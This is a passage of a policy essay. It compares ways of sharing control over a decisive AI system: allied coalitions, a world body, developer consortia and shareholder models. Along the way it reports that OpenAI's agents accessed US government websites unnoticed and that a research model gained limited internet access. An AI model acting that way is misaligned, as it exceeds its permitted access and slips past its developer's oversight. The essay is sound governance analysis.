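But the leaders would not decide independently. Nearly all the partners rely on the United States for their defence, and it could threaten or reward them one at a time. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always followed the United States, it would need the support of only one more founder, and on the same assumptions the chance of a seizure would rise to about 1 in 29. The real figure depends almost entirely on how willing the allies would be to defy the United States over something it badly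 wanted.

Some evidence suggests that they can if they act together. In 1964, COMSAT wanted to negotiate with the European countries one by one, and they refused. Chayes thought the company might have realised that separate talks were not possible. MacAskill recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington. That seems right, and a coalition would be worth more to them than a few extra points of equity. But acting together may not be enough. The Europeans held together over the sixty-day rule, but Washington found three other partners whose votes were just enough.

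The partners may also not want to refuse if the United States proposes using the system against outsiders in a way that benefits all nine founders, whose citizens make up less than a tenth of humanity. The plan promises countries in good standing that nobody will use the AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members vote on who is in good standing, and if all nine founders agree, the other countries lack the votes to stop them.

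### Would Washington accept restraint?

MacAskill gives the United States several reasons to join. Its partners would share the cost, which matters if the largest training run costs a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, as he expects on present trends. They would also give American buyers priority for chips, and researchers who dislike the idea of American dominance would be more willing to take part. The partners could also threaten to withhold the machines needed to make chips, sell them to China, bar their citizens from American projects, or build a competitor together, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus. He admits that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood".

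MacAskill thinks they would become more plausible if governments came to expect an intelligence explosion, because countries facing total disempowerment would do things they would not consider today. That is probably true of the allies. If Washington thinks AI will matter about as much as electricity, though, it has little reason to give anyone a veto. If it expects a decisive system, it has more reason to bargain but also more reason to act alone, because sole control would be more valuable and losing it more frightening. MacAskill thinks a project is more likely if Washington expects a decisive system, but that Washington is more likely to take the electricity view.

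The two precedents also differ in how much control Washington would share. It gave up its majority in Intelsat, where losing a vote might have meant the wrong satellite contract, but would not give up its veto over the nuclear force. The Trump administration's opposition to global rules on AI makes it hard to imagine Washington accepting even a limited veto soon. An agreement would also take time. Intelsat needed two years from the act of Congress to the first signatures, and MacAskill and Hadshar think negotiations over AGI might be slower, because the allies have more to bargain with and may hold out for better terms. The pair's main hope for a faster agreement is an interim treaty that leaves the hardest questions for later.

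A version Washington might sign would probably keep the American majority and veto. The allies would get a say over alignment and the release of the weights, but no kill switches on American soil. That would still be better than a purely American project, as long as the negotiations left the founders' rule in place.

### China as a minority shareholder

MacAskill leaves China off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would not accept it, but he wants China to join afterwards. The terms would be poor for China, which would have to stop training frontier models on its own. Even if it bought all of the 23% on sale and received about one more percentage point from the reserve, it would have less than a quarter of the votes and could not block a major decision alone. It would hold no part of the decryption key, have no kill switch and not count towards the six founders. China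 would therefore help pay for a system that the United States and five allies could use against it.

The Soviet Union received a milder version of this offer. The State Department's position paper lists several American approaches to the Soviets about satellites in 1963, none of which got a positive reply. When the two sides did talk, the Americans said that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, Tubby reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*. The Soviet Union stayed out and later launched a small satellite system of its own.

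Intelsat could ignore a small competitor, but an AI project cannot ignore one a few months behind, because it can slow down at dangerous moments only if it has no close rival. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. By the reasoning behind a great-power club, China has the strongest claim to a key of any country outside the nine. Leaving it out is tolerable if the coalition is far enough ahead to pause as planned and has time to negotiate better terms. If the lead is short, the plan gives China, the country most able to wreck it, very little reason not to try.

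## All states, through the United Nations or a new world body

A body open to every state, within the United Nations or separate from it, would exclude no country. An allied coalition would leave China with a reason to race, and adding China would still leave out most of the world. A decisive system could overrule every government, so people in every country have a stake in what it does. António Guterres, UN Secretary-General through December 2026, calls the UN the only body that represents the whole world and says this gives it the legitimacy to lead, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

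Including all states also has practical advantages. The main reason for giving keys to great powers is that they then need not build rival systems, and this also applies to countries that nobody yet regards as threats. The founders of a universal body would also not have to guess which countries will matter in thirty years. The UN General Assembly has grown from 51 members to 193 and kept its rule of one vote per member.

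The argument about rivals is weaker than it looks, though, because a country able to build its own decisive system would be giving that up for one vote in 193, and the others could outvote it on whatever it cared about most. Whether universal membership removes the motive to race depends on the voting rules, which people who propose world AI bodies often neglect. *International AI Institutions*, which reviews forty-nine proposals for new institutions, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority among the open questions.

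### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early plan for such a body. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to train advanced AI. Its member states would make cloud-computing companies block any other training run above a set limit. The paper suggests 10^24 floating-point operations, the same figure as in MIRI's draft treaty. Members would check each other's compliance and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

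The research would take place in one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. The staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, one of the strongest of 2023, and redesign them until they could prove the models safe. They would build anything more capable only after that. The first products would be scientific results such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share and would benefit every member.

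Hausenloy and colleagues say that powerful states such as the United States and China could champion the project with an initial coalition, as long as they credibly promised early on that all other nations could take part. But taking part mostly means obeying the moratorium and sharing the benefits. They want "narrow participation in the most advanced research", and they expect states to join even without access to it. They would choose researchers for their expertise, after security checks, with as much international representation as possible.

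The paper contains no voting rules. It says that states which would otherwise be sidelined could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but doesn't explain how. The staff must stop and wait if they cannot prove a system safe, but the plan does not assign anyone to decide whether a proof is good enough, which might be the consortium's most important decision. The paper also sets aside whether states would agree to the moratorium.

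A later version, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), adds a stop key, a kill switch that would let "world leaders" quickly halt AI development or withdraw a model from use. "World leaders" could mean two presidents or 193 heads of government. If any one of 193 leaders could use the switch, it would probably be used often, but if most of them had to agree, it might be used too late.

### What a "CERN for AI" would be

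People often call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They use the label for very different plans, most of them less universal than it suggests, and CERN itself has about two dozen member states.

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, describes one version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would first build secure chips and data centres, then work together on safety, then build AI well beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute weaker versions of it around the world. Unlike MAGIC, this plan does not start from a global ban. Brundage expects the project's lead to be so large that it can take its time over safety and smaller projects cannot catch up by neglecting it.

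Brundage wants to concentrate the capabilities in one project but share the power over them. More parties would have to approve the most important decisions, much as the American states must ratify changes to the US constitution. He does not specify the thresholds, but warns that if they are too high, a member with a secret project of its own could use its vote to slow the shared one while it caught up. He would therefore give some decisions to people chosen by lot.

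*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is much more specific about votes but proposes a much narrower membership. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years. The founding members would be the countries of the European Union and the European Economic Area, together with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each would send one political representative to a board, where votes could depend partly on how much each country had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Countries that joined later as partial members would have no vote and could use only less sensitive research and products. Admitting new members could require supermajorities of both the founders and the full membership.

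This is closer to an allied coalition without the United States than to a world body. It would compete with American and Chinese companies rather than replace them, so its members could hold every key to their own system but have no say over a decisive one built elsewhere.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States has proposed a world authority over a dangerous technology before, when it was the only country with atomic weapons. On 14 June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and would inspect and license all others.

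Giving the dangerous work to the Authority would have made cheating easier to spot. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, possessing a uranium enrichment plant would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. MAGIC would have the same advantage, since any large training run outside the facility would break the rules whatever its purpose. But Baruch would have spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, whereas MAGIC would put everything in one place. Dispersal makes it harder for a host state to seize everything, though with AI it would also create more places where someone could steal the weights.

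Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and added automatic punishment. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape penalties for breaking the agreement. He argued that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the system of control was working.

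The Soviet Union objected to this order because it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up an independent bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons and the knowledge to make more. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse, an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. The United States refused to give up its bombs without controls because it was demobilising its army and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe.

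Moscow also refused to give up its veto. It had good reason to expect to lose votes without one, since 20 of the UN's 51 founding members were Latin American states, most close to Washington. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the Soviet Union abstained when the Commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and the plan was dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union was meanwhile rushing to build its own bomb.

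Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov may not have thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, and that the American government had also lost hope by mid-1946. They warn against reading too much into a single case, but the differences they list between AI and nuclear weapons mostly make AI harder to control. Private companies lead AI development, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than a training run. A country sure it can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, whereas they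 see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

AI would raise the same problem of timing. The leading country would want to keep its model until it could verify that everyone else had stopped, and everyone else would suspect it of using the delay to get further ahead. A pause that began everywhere on the same day, including in the leader's own laboratories, would be fairer than Baruch's sequence. But inspectors would have to be ready before the pause began, and the leader would have to be willing to admit them while it was still ahead.

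### Voting on the seabed

By the 1980s the United States was the country worried about being outvoted. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982, declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind and put them under an International Seabed Authority. Each member would have one vote in the Authority's Assembly. A 36-member Council would make most operational decisions, with seats set aside for groups such as developing countries, large consumers of the minerals and investors in mining.

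President Reagan refused to sign, complaining that the voting arrangements did not give the United States influence in proportion to its interests and financial contribution. Three-quarters of the members could later change the mining rules for everybody, so the United States could be bound by amendments that the Senate had never approved. He also objected to other provisions, especially a requirement that mining companies sell their technology to the Authority.

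In 1994 the other countries met most of these demands. They guaranteed a Council seat to the largest economy, the United States, and dropped the requirement to sell technology. They also divided the Council into chambers. A substantive decision that goes to a vote now generally needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The consumers' chamber has four members, so the United States could block such a decision with two of the other members.

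President Clinton sent the revised treaty to the Senate that year, but the full Senate has never voted on it, and the United States has still not joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for seabed mining, including in international waters, under an American law of 1980. The voting rules had helped to keep the United States out at the start, but it did not join even after they were corrected twelve years later. By then American opponents had come to dislike the idea of any international body with power over the seabed. Founders of a world AI body would therefore do better to settle the voting rules before any state signs than to count on fixing them later.

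Both cases may also simply reflect whether the United States expected to win the votes. It was willing to abolish vetoes in 1946, when it could expect a majority, and objected to majority rule in 1982, when developing countries outnumbered its allies. Today it would probably resist the kind of rule that Baruch urged on the Soviet Union.

### Counting states or counting people

UN estimates for 2026 put India's population at about 1.48 billion, the United States' at about 349 million and Tuvalu's at about 9,500. If each state has one vote, a person in Tuvalu has about 155,000 times as much voting weight as a person in India and about 37,000 times as much as an American. The 97 least populous UN members could form a simple majority with under 4% of the world's population, and the 129 least populous could form a two-thirds majority with about 9%. Under either rule, governments representing fewer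 than one person in ten could in principle release a decisive system against the wishes of all the others.

Small states rarely vote as one group, so this exact coalition is unlikely. Vote buying is the greater danger. A government that wants a release could offer aid or protection to dozens of small countries for less than it would cost to win over India. A state can also gain votes by getting separate seats for its parts. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained UN seats for Ukraine and Belarus, which gave Moscow three votes.

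If votes followed population instead, India would have about 17.8% of them, China 17% and the United States 4.2%. India and China could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) would have a bare majority if they agreed. Tuvalu would have about one vote in every 870,000. One vote per person would still not give each person a say, because governments would cast the votes, including those of people who oppose them or cannot vote at home.

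A government could also inflate its population count by exaggerating its census or handing out citizenship abroad. The count could grow much faster if it ever included digital people, meaning AI systems or copies of human minds with the legal status of persons. A country that began with a million of them and doubled the number every month would overtake India in eleven months. A state with many data centres could create enough digital people to hold a majority. The founders could prevent this by counting only biological humans, or by fixing each country's share on a set date. But excluding digital people would be unjust if they deserved a vote, and fixed shares would soon look out of date, since the UN expects Nigeria's population to grow by about half by 2050.

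One compromise between these extremes is to weight votes by the square root of population, as the mathematician Lionel Penrose suggested for a world assembly in 1946. If people vote independently and at random, the chance that one person's vote decides a national election falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so this weighting gives everyone about the same influence on the final result. India would have about 390 times as many votes as Tuvalu and twice as many as the United States. But citizens do not vote at random, and the formula would still give an American government very little power.

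Another option is to require two majorities, say two-thirds of the states containing two-thirds of the world's people. Neither the small states nor the populous ones could release anything alone. But blocking a release would be easy. India and China could do it together, and so could 65 tiny states with about 1% of the population. As in a great-power club, this would matter most in emergencies when the system has to act.

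The United States could not block a decision alone under any of these rules. A chamber for countries with frontier developers, modelled on those of the Seabed Authority, could let the United States and China each do so. These great powers would then have vetoes inside a larger body, but even together they would need the consent of most other states to use the system.

### Leaks, delay and authoritarian members

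A laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries would be very hard to secure, since any employee could be working for an intelligence service. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide inclusion may reduce security, so they separate membership from access to the research. A state can hold a release key without having an engineer in the building, but it needs reliable information, because a delegate who knows only what the staff report can be misled into approving almost anything. Inspectors chosen by rival groups of states could provide that information with far fewer people inside. Brundage also suggests letting outside scientists study the models on site or through restricted connections, without giving them the weights.

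A universal body would also be slow to create and slow to act. Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea from 1973 to 1982, and the treaty took effect only in 1994. An assembly could act faster by electing a small council and a director with emergency powers like those in the MIRI draft, but the council would then in practice hold the keys for urgent decisions, and governments would have to argue again about who sits on it.

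The objection about authoritarian governments is harder to answer. By the usual measures they make up roughly half the world's states, and each one's key would go to its ruler. If 97 authoritarian states voted together, they would have a simple majority of 193 but would need 32 democracies to reach two-thirds. A high threshold therefore gives reasonable protection against a release for their own purposes, but none against obstruction. The same 97 states could stop the body from aligning the AI to protect free speech or political opposition, and the democracies could stop it from aligning the AI to suppress them. The likely result is an AI with few commitments on how governments treat their own citizens. Democracies might well prefer that to a race, though many people living under authoritarian rule would have good reason to disagree.

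### What the United Nations has now

The UN's current work on AI is mainly advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel warned in a preliminary report that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. The Dialogue has broadened participation, but it lets these countries speak without giving them a vote over anyone's AI system.

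By September the panel was describing the safeguards as "unravelling". In the same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He gave them a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. Even if governments met the deadline, such oversight might not let them stop a model, and it would not let them decide what a model does.

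Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The organization is outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), although Guterres attended the signing. Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and the founders have not given it authority over any country's AI, including China's.

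Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and host of the November summit, made the proposal closest to a key. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign AI models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of buying them. The switch would cut off Barbados's access but leave the models running everywhere else.

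## The leading developers acting together

The case for giving the keys to the developers starts from the fact that the companies running the leading models can switch them off for everybody, whereas Mottley's switch would cut off one country. The developers have the systems and the people who understand them. A council of governments would have to ask the companies' engineers what had gone wrong before it could vote, while the engineers could act within hours. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

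The companies also have good reason to distrust each other. A firm that lets a rival reach a decisive system first could lose its business, and its staff would have to live under whatever rules the rival chose. Its engineers know which shortcuts are tempting and can tell a serious safety test from a weak one. The companies have a little practice at checking each other, since OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025.

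But rivals can only monitor activity they can see. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) months earlier. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not noticed and that Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered the activity. To monitor each other, competitors would need much better access to each other's systems, which companies with trade secrets are reluctant to give.

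### A forum, a pact or a merger

The loosest kind of consortium is a forum, whose members exchange information and agree on standards while each runs its own systems. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, gives the example of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have agreed to share safety information, though few details of the agreement are public. A member that learns of a rival's dangerous model can raise the alarm but has no right to stop it.

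In a pact, each firm can stop the others. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a similar arrangement in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause similar work. The arrangement could rest on goodwill, a contract, a shared auditor or the law. It gives a rival or the auditor a stop key only if they can declare a failure. If only the model's own developer can, the others must rely on its promise to do so.

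If competing firms each held a stop key, each would like to use it on whoever is ahead. If each of six firms had a 5% chance of calling a needless halt in any month, needless halts would occur in about one month out of four. It would help if every halt also applied to the firm that called it. But a firm that is behind would still lose less from a general halt than the leader would, so it might be better to require two firms to agree.

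A merger would put the firms' researchers and computers into a single project. If the founding firms kept separate votes, those votes could serve as release keys, so that, say, four of six firms had to agree before anyone released the weights or changed what the AI was aligned to. If the firms became divisions of one company under one board, there would be no keys to share. Even with separate votes, a merger undermines the argument for a consortium, because the firms had reason to watch each other as competitors but would now all profit from the same system. A merger would at least end the race between them, which a forum cannot do.

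A pact therefore looks like the best way for developers to restrain one another, but it is also the arrangement most likely to break competition law.

### From OpenAI's charter to a standards body

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed this promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, among the company's attempts to give itself good incentives.

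OpenAI's promise to step aside for another project did not give anyone else control. OpenAI alone would judge whether the other project was close enough and careful enough, and that project could not hold OpenAI to the promise. A company also gives up least by stepping aside when it is already losing. The promise would have been more impressive if it had also covered the case where OpenAI was ahead and another project was safer.

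OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, went further by bringing in governments. It offered two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. The limit would be backed by a new international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any sufficiently capable system, require audits and restrict deployment.

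OpenAI has since retreated from the 2018 promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles no longer included it, although the old charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman wrote the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. However, sharing a product does not mean sharing control of it, and people who use ChatGPT have no vote on what OpenAI trains next.

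The leading firms' current joint project is closer to a forum. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the firms hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

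The comparison with FINRA is generous to the AI companies' proposed body. The law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and the SEC supervises it. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight for their body, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies have not said how the body would enforce its standards.

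### Who decided in 2026

OpenAI paused work twice in the second half of 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, Stan reported. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to restart, and no rival or outside body had a vote.

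Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

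Lifland (2026) was less impressed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. No competitor could have demanded the delay, prevented it or made it longer.

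These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up valuable time for safety. They are weak evidence for a consortium, though, because each firm had already decided to stop, and a rival's stop key matters when a firm wants to continue.

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

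The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force in early December. Each company must now form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

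The companies and the White House decided all this between them. No outsider had a veto, and the accord doesn't create one for future decisions. An auditor who finds a dangerous model will report to the company's own directors. Neither the auditor nor the other five companies can halt a training run, and Görgen points out that no public authority will receive the reports. Good audits would still be useful, because a rival with the power to halt a training run would need to know when to use it.

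### What competitors may agree

American law lets a company pause on its own, but competitors who agree to pause together may break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts generally treat an agreement merely to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. Felstead discusses agreed pauses as a possible example.

Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Official encouragement may not make it legal either. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Court held that tacit approval by government officials would not have made the scheme legal. The president's signature on the accord is therefore a poor defence for such an agreement.

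Joint safety research carries much less legal risk. Courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and an American law limits the damages that registered research ventures can face. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that such routes leave more room for collective safety work than developers suggest.

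EU law draws a similar line. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%, but this is little use to companies that want to agree not to do research.

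Developers asked Congress and federal regulators in 2026 for a broad antitrust exemption so they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

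Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One noted the long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Guidance would probably be enough to protect shared testing and incident reports, but it seems less likely to protect a contract that lets Google halt OpenAI's training.

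A law that ordered every developer to pause under stated conditions would avoid most of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal. Amodei's outline for legislation includes similar measures, with speed limits on AI that improves itself and rules on the pace of frontier development. But whoever enforced the law, rather than the companies, would then hold the stop key.

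### Newcomers, chief executives and China

Even if the companies got their exemption, a newcomer could ignore a pact that bound only its members and overtake them. If the pact bound newcomers too, the members would be writing rules for competitors who had no vote. A fair pact could admit any company that passes a published threshold, such as the computing power used in its largest training run, and place no rules on companies below it. OpenAI's 2023 text would have exempted projects below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits. Such a threshold protects small firms, but a firm that crosses it would need a vote immediately, because that is when the established companies would most want to slow it down.

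A more basic objection is that nobody chose these companies to make decisions for the world. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever acknowledged in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds and defaults for AI systems, and that they did not yet know how to arrange this. The best reply is that a company needs no public mandate to switch off its own model, and rivals who agree to switch off each other's models take little from anyone else. This is a fair defence of stop keys but not of release keys, because choosing what a decisive system is aligned to would mean governing people without their consent.

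The number of companies may also overstate the number of independent decisions. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and Musk controls SpaceX, so each can replace the directors who oversee him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were leaving. Anthropic's independent trust is formally a stronger check. A consortium could insist that independent directors cast each company's vote, but this would do little where one shareholder can replace them. Six people could then control the six keys, few enough to raise the danger of a joint seizure of power.

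All six signatories of the accord are American, and the president announced it while rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a pact among them could give them about a year at most before they lost their lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement.

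The consortium could invite Chinese developers, who would bring useful knowledge, and a pact that included them could last longer. But Beijing could direct how they used their keys, and Washington might try to do the same with the American firms. The result could resemble a great-power club in which neither government had openly accepted any obligations.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department gives some idea of whether a company can refuse its host state. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

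Two courts have reached different conclusions about separate designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

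A company can refuse, but the government can penalize it for doing so, and the law has not settled how severely. The appeals court's reasoning is more worrying for a consortium than the penalty. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A stop key gives its holder the same kind of ability. If the reasoning stands, the government could treat any company with a key to a system the military relies on as a danger to national security.

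Acting together would give the companies more bargaining power, because a government that loses one supplier can turn to another but cannot easily replace all of them. But a joint refusal to supply would raise its own antitrust problems, since competitors who boycott a customer together can also violate antitrust law. It would also give the government more reason to compel them. The two sides have fought in court over today's models, but if the system were decisive, the host state might act before a court could rule.

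### How governments stopped Libra

Governments have already faced a group of companies that wanted to run something states usually control. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a global digital currency backed by a reserve of bank deposits and government debt. A Geneva-based association of companies and charities would manage it. The 28 founding members, including Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, hoped to have about 100 members by the launch. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, and Facebook would have no more votes than any other founder.

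This did not reassure governments. In September France and Germany declared that no private entity could claim monetary power, which they considered part of national sovereignty. In October two American senators wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that taking part could bring closer scrutiny of all their payment business. Within days all three had left. PayPal had already gone, and three more followed, so only 21 members signed the association's charter on 14 October.

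The association spent two years trying to satisfy the regulators. It replaced its planned single world currency with coins tied to national currencies, changed its name to Diem and moved its main operations to the United States. In January 2022 it sold its assets to a Californian bank, saying talks with federal regulators had made clear that the project could not go ahead.

The governments did not need to outvote Facebook or seize anything, because the Libra consortium shrank when they put pressure on individual members with valuable business elsewhere. AI developers are at least as exposed to such pressure, since they need chips, electricity, export permits and government contracts. Distributing votes evenly did not help Libra, because critics still saw it as Facebook's project, and people might view a consortium led by OpenAI or Google in the same way.

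An AI consortium would differ from Libra in two important ways. Most governments saw little to gain from Libra, but a consortium's host state might want its system enough to take it over rather than close it. Libra also needed permission before it could launch, while companies that had already built a decisive system might not need permission from anyone.

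## Shareholders around the world

Company shares usually carry votes, so people outside the AI companies could in principle buy some control over a decisive system. Bostrom's open global investment model builds on this idea. One or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere can buy their shares. The host state, probably the United States, regulates the companies and can keep unsafe products off the market. It also promises not to nationalise the companies, single them out for punitive taxes or force foreign owners to sell.

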